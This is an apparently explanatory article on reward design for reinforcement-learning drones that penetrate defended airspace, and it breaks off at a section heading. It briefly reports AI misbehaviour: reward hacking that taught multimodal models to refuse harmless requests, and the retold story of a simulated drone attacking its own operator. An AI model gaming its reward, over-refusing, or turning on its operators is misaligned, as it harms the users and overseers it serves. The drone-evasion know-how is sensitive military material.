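# Reinforcement learning for autonomous combat drones: reward design for survival and mission completion, and the safety constraints it must encode

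## What a penetration mission is, and how a policy for it is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it for robots, games and communication networks, and some military researchers use it to train drones to cross airspace that an opponent is watching. Training begins in a simulator, where the drone flies the same kind of mission thousands of times. The simulator scores every flight, and the training program shifts the drone's behaviour toward whatever scored well. The learned behaviour therefore depends heavily on what the designers chose to score.

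A penetration mission is a flight through defended airspace to a goal. The goal may be an area to photograph or an object to attack, and the flying problem is much the same for both. The opponent has radars or patrolling aircraft that can each detect the drone within a certain range, and time spent within that range is called exposure. Defenders tend to place their sensors around likely goals and across the direct approaches to them, so a direct route usually involves more exposure than a detour. A detour uses more fuel and time, and a drone that takes too long a detour may never arrive.

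The main published example is *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China. It simulates one drone that must reach a target area as quickly as possible while hostile drones patrol. The drone's task is reconnaissance, so it carries sensors but no weapon, and the hostile drones can destroy it once they detect it.

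Fu and Yang first write the conflict as a weighted sum of costs, F = α₁C₁ + α₂C₂. C₁ is the length of the path, summed from one waypoint to the next. C₂ is the threat along the path. Each threat adds nothing while the drone stays beyond a safety distance, and adds more the closer the drone comes within it. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much extra distance is worth flying to avoid a given amount of threat. Someone has to choose them, because they can't be derived from the geometry.

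### Planning on a known map

The problem is much older than the learning methods. Lee's 1995 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Route optimization model for strike aircraft*, modelled the airspace as a three-dimensional grid of points, with arcs joining neighbouring points. The length of each arc represented the risk of radar detection along it rather than distance, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm would find the least risky route.

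If the chance of detection on each leg is independent of the others, the chance of arriving undetected is the product of the chances of escaping detection on each leg. A direct route with a single leg at 30% risk leaves a 70% chance of arriving undetected, while a detour of three legs at 5% each leaves 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Shortest-path algorithms add values along a route rather than multiply them, but taking the logarithm of each leg's chance of escape turns the product into a sum, so these algorithms can be used to compare routes.

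Without a limit on distance or fuel, such a planner would accept a detour of any length to avoid a little risk. Lee therefore added a fuel limit as a constraint, which is separate from the quantity being minimised and must hold however much risk could be avoided by breaking it. Lee enforced the limit with Lagrangian relaxation, which adds a penalty for fuel use to the shortest-path problem, solves it, and then adjusts the penalty and solves again until the route meets the limit. Test problems with 240,000 points and more than two million arcs took two to three minutes on a 1995 workstation. *Aircraft routing under the risk of detection* has the same structure, with a cap on route length in place of the fuel limit. Both methods minimise one of the competing quantities and set a fixed limit on the other, whereas Fu and Yang's weighted sum allows a gain in either to offset a loss in the other.

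*The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning* (Nguyen, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2025) also covers many other planning tools, including graph search, linear and integer programming, and evolutionary methods, which combine and vary candidate routes to find better ones. The best-known graph search, A\*, ranks each cell by the distance already travelled plus an estimate of the distance left, and a designer can add danger or energy to that ranking. These methods give efficient answers that a person can inspect when the surroundings are reasonably orderly. Nguyen and colleagues find that they cope less well when the problem has many dimensions and the answer must come in real time.

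Game theory accounts for the opponent's reactions, which a map also leaves out. The planner lists the manoeuvres open to each side, scores every pairing, and computes the best choice against an adversary who also chooses well. This has worked outside simulation. Fu and Yang cite a 2002 project by Vidal and colleagues that ran pursuit strategies on real aerial and ground vehicles. But Fu and Yang object that game theory first needs a detailed and idealised mathematical description of the environment and the pursuit, and that real air combat is hard to describe that way. They also object that optimisation methods usually rely on a map of the whole area in advance, and can settle on a route that is better than similar routes but not the best available.

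Reinforcement learning does the hard computation during training, which may be slow. Afterwards, the drone only needs to look up or quickly calculate a response to its sensor readings. Nguyen and colleagues describe a civilian drone that collects data from ground sensors. It was rewarded for the data it collected and penalized for near-collisions, no-fly zone violations, each move it made, and running out of time before landing. It adapted to changes in the number and position of the sensors without retraining.

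The case for switching to learning is weaker than it can sound, though. Some older graph planners, such as D\* Lite, can also repair a route when the map changes. Learning can also settle on poor local solutions, and Nguyen and colleagues add that it brings new problems of safety, explainability and reliability. In Fu and Yang's tests, a standard learned policy reached the goal less often than either the optimisation method or the game-theoretic one. Learning outperformed both only after they divided the mission among several specialised policies.

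### A drone on a grid

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) teaches the classical methods on a small grid-world, and adding a danger zone is enough to turn it into a penetration mission. The example here uses a grid five cells wide and three high. The drone starts at the left end of the middle row, the goal is at the right end, and the danger zone is the cell halfway between them.

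The state is whatever describes the drone's situation, which here is just the cell it occupies. An action is a move of one cell north, south, east or west. After each action the simulator hands back a reward, a single number. Say that every move costs 1, entering the danger cell costs a further 5, and reaching the goal earns 10. The formula that produces these numbers is the reward function, and because it adds several terms into one number it is a composite reward. A negative term is a penalty. (Fu and Yang's composite reward has terms for progress and arrival, exposure, leaving the permitted area and time under attack.)

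One flight from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward it collects. Usually the total is a discounted one. The discount factor, written γ, is a number just below 1 by which each later step's reward shrinks, so that the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and so on. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward would count, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and at γ = 1 all future rewards would count equally. Here are the two sensible routes across the grid:

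| Route | Reward at each move | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the danger cell, 4 moves | −1, −6, −1, +9 | 1 | −0.65 |
| Around it, 6 moves | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +9 | 4 | 1.22 |

The detour scores higher in both columns, but discounting favours the short route even before any danger penalty is applied. The 10 points for the goal are worth 7.29 when they arrive on the fourth move and only 5.90 on the sixth. Without discounting, any danger penalty above 2 makes the drone take the detour. With γ = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed about 2.9. A designer who changes γ to improve training therefore also changes how much danger the drone will accept.

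A policy is the learned rule that maps what the aircraft observes to what it does next. On the grid it could be a list with one move for each cell, such as north from the start and east along the top row. More generally, a policy gives each possible action a probability. The surroundings can also be random, so training seeks the highest *expected* return, the average over many flights. If the defender shoots down one in four drones that enter the danger cell, ending the episode, then the straight route returns 1 in three flights out of four and −7 in the fourth, for an average of −1, ignoring discounting. This reward function has no term for the loss of the aircraft, so a drone that is shot down loses only what it would have earned on the rest of the flight.

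In Q-learning, a common method for learning a policy from repeated flights, the program estimates the return it can expect from making each move in each cell and choosing well afterwards. All the estimates start at zero, so the drone moves mostly at random on its first flights. After each move, the program adds the reward it just received to γ times the best estimate available in the new cell, then shifts the old estimate part of the way toward that sum. If it shifts halfway each time, the first move east into the goal raises the estimate for that move from 0 to 4.5, half of the 9 points received. On a later flight, a move into the cell beside the goal earns −1 plus 0.9 × 4.5, or 3.05, and its own estimate rises to about 1.5. Over many flights, the reward at the goal raises the estimates for moves progressively closer to the start, while the estimate for entering the danger cell falls. The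 policy usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random because the program can't judge a route it hasn't tried. After enough flights, the drone learns to go around the danger cell without an explicit rule to do so.

The first practical pitfall Bista lists is confusing reward with value. In the grid, entering an ordinary cell next to the goal brings the same reward of −1 as entering one near the start. But the learned policy follows value, the return the drone can expect from a cell onward, which differs greatly between the two cells.

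Real problems have too many combinations of states and actions to list in a table. In Fu and Yang's simulation, the state includes the positions and velocities of the drone and its opponent and the location of the destination, and the actions are changes of speed and heading. A neural network therefore estimates the returns, which is why the method is called "deep" reinforcement learning. The updates follow the same logic as before, but people can no longer read the policy line by line, as they can on a grid of fifteen cells, to check what the drone would do in each place.

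### Three functions behind the word "autonomous"

A drone that follows such a policy steers itself, so in everyday speech it is autonomous. Whether it is an autonomous weapon is a separate question, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what that term means. The term covers at least three functions, which different people or machines may perform: flying the route, choosing the target, and releasing the weapon.

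The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its definition on the last two. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, reissued in 2026, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the system, it strikes when its sensors detect something, such as heat, shape or movement, that matches a general target profile. That person does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) similarly describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that identify a target and destroy it without manual human control.

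The ICRC states that autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous in this sense. The definition also does not require artificial intelligence; a landmine, for example, meets it. The table applies the definition to a few cases.

| System | Who or what steers | Who or what chooses the target | Who or what releases force | Autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
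| Landmine | Nothing, it stays put | The device | The device | Yes |
| Missile that locks on to a target a person has chosen | The missile | A person | A person | Not on that ground |
| Fu and Yang's reconnaissance drone | A learned policy | No one, it attacks nothing | No one, it is unarmed | No |
| Armed drone with a learned route, where a person picks the target and orders the attack | A learned policy | A person | A person | Not on that ground |
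| The same drone with software doing all three | A learned policy | Software | Software | Yes |

A weapon can also count as autonomous when a human supervises it. The ICRC includes ship-defence guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles, even when an operator is watching and can stop the guns. It wants new treaty rules to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

On this reading, Fu and Yang's drone falls outside the debate about autonomous weapons. It would also fall outside the main American policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which exempts unarmed platforms. That classification is right for the drone they simulated, but a policy trained to reach a place without being detected could steer an armed aircraft just as well, and drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters, have already made test flights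 in 2026.

The three functions are harder to separate in flight than in a table. A policy that picks the route also determines when the aircraft arrives, from which side, how much fuel it has left to wait, and whether it still has a radio link. The route therefore limits what a person can see, and how much time they have, when deciding whether to attack.

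## The four terms of the reward: goal, threat, boundary and time under attack

Fu and Yang add four terms to get the reward at each step of a simulated flight. In the table, λ is the weight on progress, and each C is a constant that the designers choose, positive for reaching the target area and negative in the other three terms.

| Term | Reward at each step | What the simulator has to measure |
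|---|---|---|
| Progress and goal | −λ × (new distance to target − old distance), plus C_dest on entering the target area | Positions of the drone and the target |
| Threat | C_enemy if the nearest opponent is within detection range, otherwise 0 | Distance to the nearest opponent |
| Boundary | C_out if the drone is outside the permitted area, otherwise 0 | The drone's position and the edges of the area |
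| Time under attack | C_fail if the accumulated time under threat exceeds a limit, T_safe, otherwise 0 | A running count of that time |

Fu and Yang publish the distances in their simulator and the discount factor, 0.99. They don't publish λ, T_safe or any of the four Cs, so a reader can't work out how much exposure their drone would accept to arrive sooner. A reader can still tell from the form of each term what behaviour it encourages. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented unless a source is cited.

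### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for a penetration mission, which researchers call a sparse reward, scores only the outcome, with a positive number for arrival and a negative one for the loss of the drone. It leaves the designer little to get wrong, because there are no intermediate bonuses that the drone could collect instead of completing the mission. But training provides no information about reaching the goal until a flight gets there by chance, which happens quickly on a grid of fifteen cells but hardly ever in a large defended area.

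Lee and Kim (2019) ran into this problem in *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution*, where a simulated combat drone had to reach a target protected by missiles. The reward was zero except for the outcome of a missile encounter, arrival at the target, and a 0.01 penalty for flying at top speed. Four standard learning methods failed to find a short route that avoided the missiles. Lee and Kim then added an exploration bonus, extra reward for reaching unfamiliar positions, and had the program imitate its own best past flights. That version still settled on a poor route in one trial out of three. Two refined versions, which also penalised positions the drone kept revisiting, found the intended route.

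A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, give +1000 for winning a simulated battle and −1000 for losing it. They note that other researchers have trained air-combat policies on results alone, but find that this often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. They therefore add one dense term for a good position and another for incoming missiles, and weight the three terms 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, values they chose empirically. Anyone who adds a dense term to a sparse one has to check how their totals compare. Here a win is worth 300 points and a perfect position up to 0.4 per step, so 750 steps in a perfect position would earn as much as winning, before discounting.

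### Progress and the goal bonus

Fu and Yang's dense term is the one for progress:

R_nav = −λ(d_t − d_{t−1}) + C_dest (on arrival only)

Here d_t is the straight-line distance to the target at step t. The drone gains λ for each unit it flies closer and loses λ for each unit it flies away, so it gets useful feedback from its first move. Fu and Yang write that positive rewards are sparse and come only near the target, but under the formula every step towards the target through safe airspace earns a positive reward. Either their program contains something the formula leaves out, or the remark is a mistake.

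Without the penalty for moving away, a drone could earn reward indefinitely by flying back and forth. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus that rewarded approach without penalizing retreat. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs, and the resulting policies moved in loops in almost every test. With Fu and Yang's formula, the reward for a step forward and the penalty for a step back cancel out almost exactly.

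The formula's weakness is that it measures distance in a straight line. If defended airspace lies across the direct route, every step into it earns progress reward, while the first steps of a detour may lose some. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied a similar layout on a nine-by-nine grid, where a strip of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal and a step into the lava ends the episode. They compared a sparse reward with two progress rewards, one based on straight-line distance and the other on the length of the shortest safe path. Each figure in the table comes from ten training runs in which the program observed only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid.

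| Reward | Success at the end of training | Episodes ending in lava, early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 76% | 22.5% |
| Sparse plus straight-line progress | 61% | 53.3% |
| Sparse plus safe-path progress | 93% | 28.9% |

Results varied too much between runs to show whether the straight-line version learned faster or slower than the sparse one, but the safe-path version learned faster than both. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite work by Zhang and colleagues on fast drone flight among obstacles. At the highest speed, about 44% of flights succeeded with a path-based reward and none succeeded with a straight-line reward.

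The obstacles in these experiments are fixed, but Fu and Yang's opponents patrol, so the shortest safe path would change during the flight. A simulator could recalculate the path because it has every object's position, but that would take more computation than measuring a straight line.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewarding progress is a form of reward shaping, which means giving extra reward along the way so that the policy learns before it first reaches the goal. The risk is that the extra reward changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

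F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a flight of T moves, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is zero wherever a flight can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every route from the same start therefore gains the same amount, and the best route doesn't change.

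The condition about endings is easy to overlook. Müller and Kudenko explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Nothing subtracts it after the last step, so a flight that ends in a high-potential state would keep a bonus. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately drops the condition, giving up the guarantee in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

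Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward is safe in every problem, although another kind may do no harm in a particular one. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes the potential stays fixed during training. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically cover a potential that the designer keeps adjusting.

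Another way to understand the result is to think of shaping as an initial guess that experience later corrects. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting each Q-value estimate at the potential of its state, rather than at zero as in the grid example.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but training may still fail to find it. Both progress rewards in the lava experiment had the exact potential-based form, yet their success rates were 61% and 93%. The requirement that the potential be zero wherever an episode ends even encouraged some early deaths. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rose towards zero at the goal, but the lava also ends the episode, so its potential had to be zero too. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava brought an immediate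 shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The difference cancels out over a whole episode, but a program early in training has not yet learned that.

### The missing discount factor

Fu and Yang describe their progress term as potential-based. The natural potential for it is Φ = −λd, which rises as the distance d shrinks. Writing d for the old distance and d′ for the new one, the exact shaping reward is

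F = γ(−λd′) − (−λd) = −λ(d′ − d) + λ(1 − γ)d′

The first part of the result is Fu and Yang's progress term, and they leave out the second. Rearranged,

progress term = F − λ(1 − γ)d′

The two are equal only if γ = 1. At Fu and Yang's value of 0.99, their term equals neutral shaping plus a penalty of 0.01 × λ × d′ at every step before the last. The penalty grows with distance from the target and continues until the drone arrives, so it favours faster arrival. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive the same split starting from neutral shaping, which therefore includes a small positive reward at every step, even when the drone stands still. That reward makes up for the value that later progress loses through discounting, so leaving it out penalises delay more.

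The grid from the previous section shows how this can change the best route. The danger cell still costs 5, γ is still 0.9, and distance is the number of moves to the goal. With λ = 3, the discounted returns are:

| Route | No progress reward | Fu and Yang's form | Exact potential-based form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the danger cell | −0.65 | 9.67 | 11.35 |
| Around it | 1.22 | 9.28 | 13.22 |

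Exact shaping adds 12 to both routes, so the detour stays ahead. Fu and Yang's form makes the dangerous route better once λ exceeds about 2.5, because a drone taking the detour first moves away from the goal and earns its progress reward later. At γ = 0.99 the effect is much weaker, and λ would have to exceed about 32 on this small grid. But real flights have many more steps. If a drone waits 100 steps for a patrol to pass, all the progress reward it earns afterwards is worth 63% less. The goal bonus shrinks by the same proportion, but it would under exact shaping too.

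The difference is larger at the last step. If the drone is lost at distance d from the target, exact shaping adds λd to the reward, because the potential jumps to zero. Fu and Yang's formula omits this term, so losing the drone far from the target lowers the return more than it would under exact shaping. This encourages caution, at least early in the flight, and partly offsets the pressure to hurry.

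*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, also notes that shaping without the discount correction is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A change may be acceptable here, since Fu and Yang want the drone to arrive as quickly as possible. But λ also changes how much danger the drone will accept to save time, although it looks like a setting that only helps training. A separate penalty for each step would make the preference for speed explicit and let the designers set it directly.

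### The threat penalty

The threat term is C_enemy everywhere inside the detection circle, so a step towards the edge is penalised as much as a step towards the opponent. The progress term does give a direction, but it points towards the target, which may be on the far side of the circle.

A policy can still learn to leave the circle because it follows value rather than immediate reward. Positions near the edge have fewer penalties ahead of them, so their value estimates rise first, followed by those of positions deeper inside, much as the goal reward spread back across the grid. This takes many flights through the circle, and it is harder when the circle moves with a patrolling opponent.

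The planning cost that Fu and Yang define at the start of their paper doesn't have this problem, because it grows as the drone gets closer to a threat. It also adds up all the threats in range, while the reward counts only the nearest opponent and so gives a drone within range of three opponents the same penalty as a drone within range of one. The reward's penalty is zero just outside the circle, so the best route may run along the edge, where a small error in the estimated distance can lead to detection.

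Other designs make the penalty grow with proximity. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Pathfinding for Multiple UAVs Facing Abrupt Hazardous Areas*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) train civilian drones to avoid one another and hazards that appear suddenly. Each drone or hazard has a warning zone, and the penalty rises linearly from 0 at the outer edge to 1 at the point of collision, so moving outwards immediately improves the score. A separate weight on this term sets how strongly the drones avoid risk, and a collision adds a further penalty of 500.

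The goal term used by Wu and colleagues also favours haste, more openly than Fu and Yang's. At each step it subtracts the remaining distance as a fraction of the starting distance, so a drone that stays at its starting point loses 1 per step. A crash might end these penalties, but for a single drone with no other running penalty, crashing early is still worse than waiting. With their discount factor of 0.99, a drone that waits forever at the starting point loses 100 in total, compared with 500 for a collision.

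In Li and colleagues' air-combat reward, the penalty applies only when the aircraft detects an incoming missile. It grows exponentially as the missile approaches, so it rises fastest at close range. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.37 at a chosen safety distance and 1 at contact.

Graded penalties have flat spots too. If a drone is on the straight line between two equal threats and inside both warning zones, moving along that line doesn't change a linear penalty, because the drone gets closer to one threat as it leaves the other. Only a sideways move improves the score. The designer also has to choose how the penalty rises as the drone gets closer to a threat. This determines, for example, whether spending one step close to an opponent is worse than spending four near the edge of its warning zone. None of these papers bases that choice on a measured chance of losing the aircraft.

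### The boundary penalty

A boundary penalty discourages crossing but does not prevent it. Suppose the penalty is 2 for each step outside the permitted area (C_out) and 5 for each step within detection range. A route that spends two steps outside to avoid one step of exposure then incurs a penalty of 4 instead of 5, so the best policy takes it. Raising C_out makes crossings rarer, but other rewards could still combine to outweigh the penalty. If a boundary must hold whatever the reward, the designer has to enforce it separately from the reward function.

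How much reward the drone loses by crossing the boundary also depends on whether the crossing ends the flight, which Fu and Yang leave unclear. If it doesn't, the formula subtracts C_out for every step outside, and the drone loses little by briefly cutting a corner. If it does, the drone also loses all the reward it could still have earned, including the goal bonus.

The policy's listed inputs do not include the edges of the permitted area. The policy can learn a fixed boundary by linking penalties to its own position, but if another mission had a different boundary, it would have no input showing where that boundary was.

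In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) set the boundary penalty high enough that a simulated aircraft ends with a negative total if it destroys both opponents in the training scenario and then flies out of the area. An aircraft earns between 1 and 2 points for each opponent it destroys and loses 5 for leaving. The same penalty would be too small with three opponents, because an aircraft could earn up to 6 points and still have a positive total after leaving.

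### Time under attack

The fourth term is zero until the time under attack passes the limit, and then imposes a large penalty. Suppose each step of exposure carries a penalty of 1, the limit is five steps, and exceeding it adds a penalty of 50. The total penalty is then 5 after five steps under attack and 56 after six. A policy that maximises reward will therefore accept up to five steps under attack whenever this saves enough time elsewhere.

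The threshold rule doesn't reflect real danger. If each step under attack carried a 10% chance of losing the drone, only 59% of drones would survive five steps. Under the rule they all survive, because the published reward has no other term for being hit. A policy trained this way learns to treat short attacks as harmless, which would be dangerous if the limit is longer than a real aircraft could survive.

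Fu and Yang also describe the rule in two slightly different ways. Their text refers to a drone that "remains under attack" for too long, which suggests one unbroken attack, while the formula uses accumulated time under threat. The time limit applies to each attack separately if the count restarts whenever the drone escapes the threat, but to the whole flight if the count never restarts.

On either reading, the right action depends on how much of the allowance is left, but the policy's listed inputs do not include the count of steps under attack. Two flights could reach the same position at the same speed with the same opponent nearby, one with no steps under attack so far and the other with five. With the numbers above, the penalty for the next step under attack is 1 on the first flight and 51 on the second. The policy receives the same inputs on both, so it must respond the same way. Because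 its estimate will be some average of the two cases, it will be too cautious on the first flight and too bold on the second. A network with memory could keep its own count. Fu and Yang mention such a network at one point, but elsewhere they describe the standard kind, which has no memory.

### A penalty-only reward for escaping

Designers often add a small reward at every step for staying away from opponents, assuming that more feedback helps. Selmonaj and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulated air battle with two aircraft on each side, comparing three rewards for a policy trained only to survive.

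| Reward | Penalties | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | −2 for being destroyed, −2 for destroying a friendly aircraft, −5 for leaving the area | None |
| With distance | The same | +0.1 beyond 13 km from opponents, −0.1 within 6 km |
| With distance and speed | The same | +0.1 when far away and fast, −0.1 when close and slow |

The opponents followed scripted rules, and each training battle lasted at most 300 steps. Selmonaj and colleagues measured survival by average battle length, which was longest with the penalty-only reward and slightly shorter with the other two. In 1,000 test battles for each reward, the policies trained with per-step rewards suffered more defeats, especially the policy also rewarded for speed, whose aircraft flew out of the area more often. Selmonaj and colleagues then trained the penalty-only version against their strongest fighting policy.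 It escaped without losing an aircraft in more than half of the battles with up to three aircraft on each side.

Battle length is an imperfect measure of survival, because a battle also ends when one side destroys all the other's aircraft. The escaping aircraft could still fire, so some short battles may have been victories. The higher number of defeats in the tests is stronger evidence against the per-step rewards.

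Selmonaj and colleagues explain the result by saying that an aircraft can collect so many small rewards that its total stays positive even after an opponent destroys it. Twenty steps at +0.1 cancel the penalty of 2, and a full battle could yield 30. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training compares what the aircraft can gain or lose from each point onwards, and the rewards it has already collected are the same whatever it does next.

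The discount factor may be another reason for the extra exits Selmonaj and colleagues saw, although they did not test this explanation. At their value of 0.95, an endless series of +0.1 rewards is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2, and an endless series of −0.1 is worth −2. Moving from close range to long range can therefore gain up to 4 points, not far below the penalty of 5 for leaving the area, so a fast run towards the edge can be worth the risk of crossing it.

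The penalty-only reward also encourages the aircraft to stay alive longer, without a separate reward for survival, because discounting shrinks later penalties. The discounted penalty for being destroyed after t steps is 2 × 0.95ᵗ, so surviving another 14 steps roughly halves it. This incentive fades with time, and after 100 steps the penalty is only about 0.01.

A penetration mission can't use this reward unchanged. The drone would gain nothing by arriving, so its best policy would be to stay away from the defended area. The mission needs a positive reward for reaching the goal. If this is a single bonus on arrival, the drone can't collect more of it by flying longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes a general distinction between one-time bonuses and rewards repeated at every step. One-time bonuses can still change which route is best, but repeated rewards are more of a problem because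 they can favour longer flights or a delayed ending.

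## How the weights set the price of losing the aircraft

When a designer adds several terms into one reward, a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. The relative sizes of the terms therefore set the trade-offs between completing the mission, keeping the aircraft and obeying the rules. Even if the designer chooses the goal reward to speed up training and guesses the loss penalty, those two values determine how many completed missions an aircraft is worth.

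### A drone with three choices

Suppose a drone can fly directly to its goal, take a detour or stay at home. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and 0 for staying home, the penalty for losing the aircraft is L, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Choice | Steps to the goal | Chance of arriving | When a loss would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 90% | Step 5 |
| Detour | 30 | 98% | Step 15 |
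| Stay home | None | 0% | Never |

The first step's reward counts in full, as on the grid earlier, so the goal reward shrinks nine times on the direct route and 29 times on the detour. Multiplying each outcome by its chance gives the expected returns:

Direct: 0.90 × 100 × 0.99⁹ − 0.10 × L × 0.99⁴ = 82.2 − 0.0961L

Detour: 0.98 × 100 × 0.99²⁹ − 0.02 × L × 0.99¹⁴ = 73.2 − 0.0174L

The direct route and the detour have equal returns when L is about 114, and the detour's return falls to zero when L is about 4,200. The best policy is to fly direct when L is below this range, take the detour when L is within it, and not fly at all when L is above it.

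| Loss penalty | Direct | Detour | Stay home | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 0 | Direct |
| 130 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 0 | Detour |
| 1,000 | −13.8 | 55.8 | 0 | Detour |
| 5,000 | −398.1 | −13.7 | 0 | Stay home |

The drone's choice depends only on the ratio of the loss penalty to the goal reward. It flies direct if an aircraft is worth less than 1.14 completed missions, and stays home if it is worth more than about 42. With a penalty of 200 and a goal reward of 100, it takes the detour. If the designer doubles the goal reward to 200 and leaves the penalty unchanged, the drone flies direct, because the aircraft is now worth one completed mission instead of two.

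Raising the penalty from 110 to 120 cuts losses from 10% of flights to 2%, but raising it further to 4,000 has no effect. A designer who tries a few values between 120 and 4,000 could easily conclude that the weight doesn't matter. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found similar plateaus in a simulation of human arm movements. In one task, any completion bonus between 0.5 and 100 gave perfect accuracy when effort carried no penalty, but the task failed when the effort penalty was too large. In an exact example from *IncentRL* (2026), raising the weight on a competing preference from 0.5 to 0.75 changes the best action from one that earns the full task reward to one that earns none of it.

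As on the grid, the discount factor also affects how heavily losing the aircraft counts. Without discounting, the returns would be 90 − 0.1L and 98 − 0.02L, so the detour would be better even with no loss penalty. The drone takes the route with five times the risk only because of discounting.

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for late losses, as it did under the penalty-only reward for escaping, although the owner loses the same aircraft whenever the loss occurs. A 2.6% risk of loss at step 29 adds no more to the expected penalty than a 2% risk at step 2, so the reward favors postponing danger rather than reducing it.

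### Reading the price out of a published reward

Anyone who has the weights can calculate how much risk of losing the aircraft they make acceptable. Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, find the success rate at which a reward function gives setting out and staying put the same score. If we ignore discounting, as they do, a drone with a goal reward of 100 and a loss penalty of 100 breaks even at 50% survival. With a penalty of 500, it breaks even at 83%.

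They applied the test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under seven of them, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 have. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The test can't be run on Fu and Yang's reward because they don't publish the weights.

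Knox and colleagues take seriously a practical argument for low penalties. A policy flies badly early in training, and if it survives the detour only half the time, any loss penalty above 86 makes staying home the better choice. A penalty of 500 would suit a trained drone, but it could teach an untrained one never to leave, and the drone would then gain no experience to learn from. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related failure, in which lopsided rewards taught models that handle text and images to refuse harmless requests.

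A designer can also decide first how many completed missions an aircraft is worth, then derive the weights from that. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking a person to compare pairs of invented outcomes, choosing each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. For the drone, the first question might be whether losing one aircraft is worse than giving up 50 completed missions. If the initial range is 0 to 100 missions per aircraft, seven answers would narrow it to less than one mission. The method assumes that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences.

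Even well-chosen weights may not produce the intended behaviour. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two language models to write formal descriptions of business processes. Giving syntax 60% of the reward lowered one model's syntax score to 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward. The second model responded to the weights somewhat better.

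Any harm that the formula leaves out has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier warning by Amodei and colleagues that omitting something "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If drones lost on the direct route fell on a town, the two formulas for the expected return would stay the same, and so would the best policy. Fu and Yang's four terms include nothing for people on the ground. The same kind of omission underlies the widely repeated 2023 story of a simulated drone attacking its own operator, which the officer who told it later called a thought experiment.

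Even if the reward includes a penalty for harming bystanders, enough mission reward can still outweigh it, as with the boundary penalty. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about scaled and summed rewards in general. A penalty also does not replace the judgement about a particular attack that the legal rule of proportionality requires.

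### Three specialists in place of one compromise

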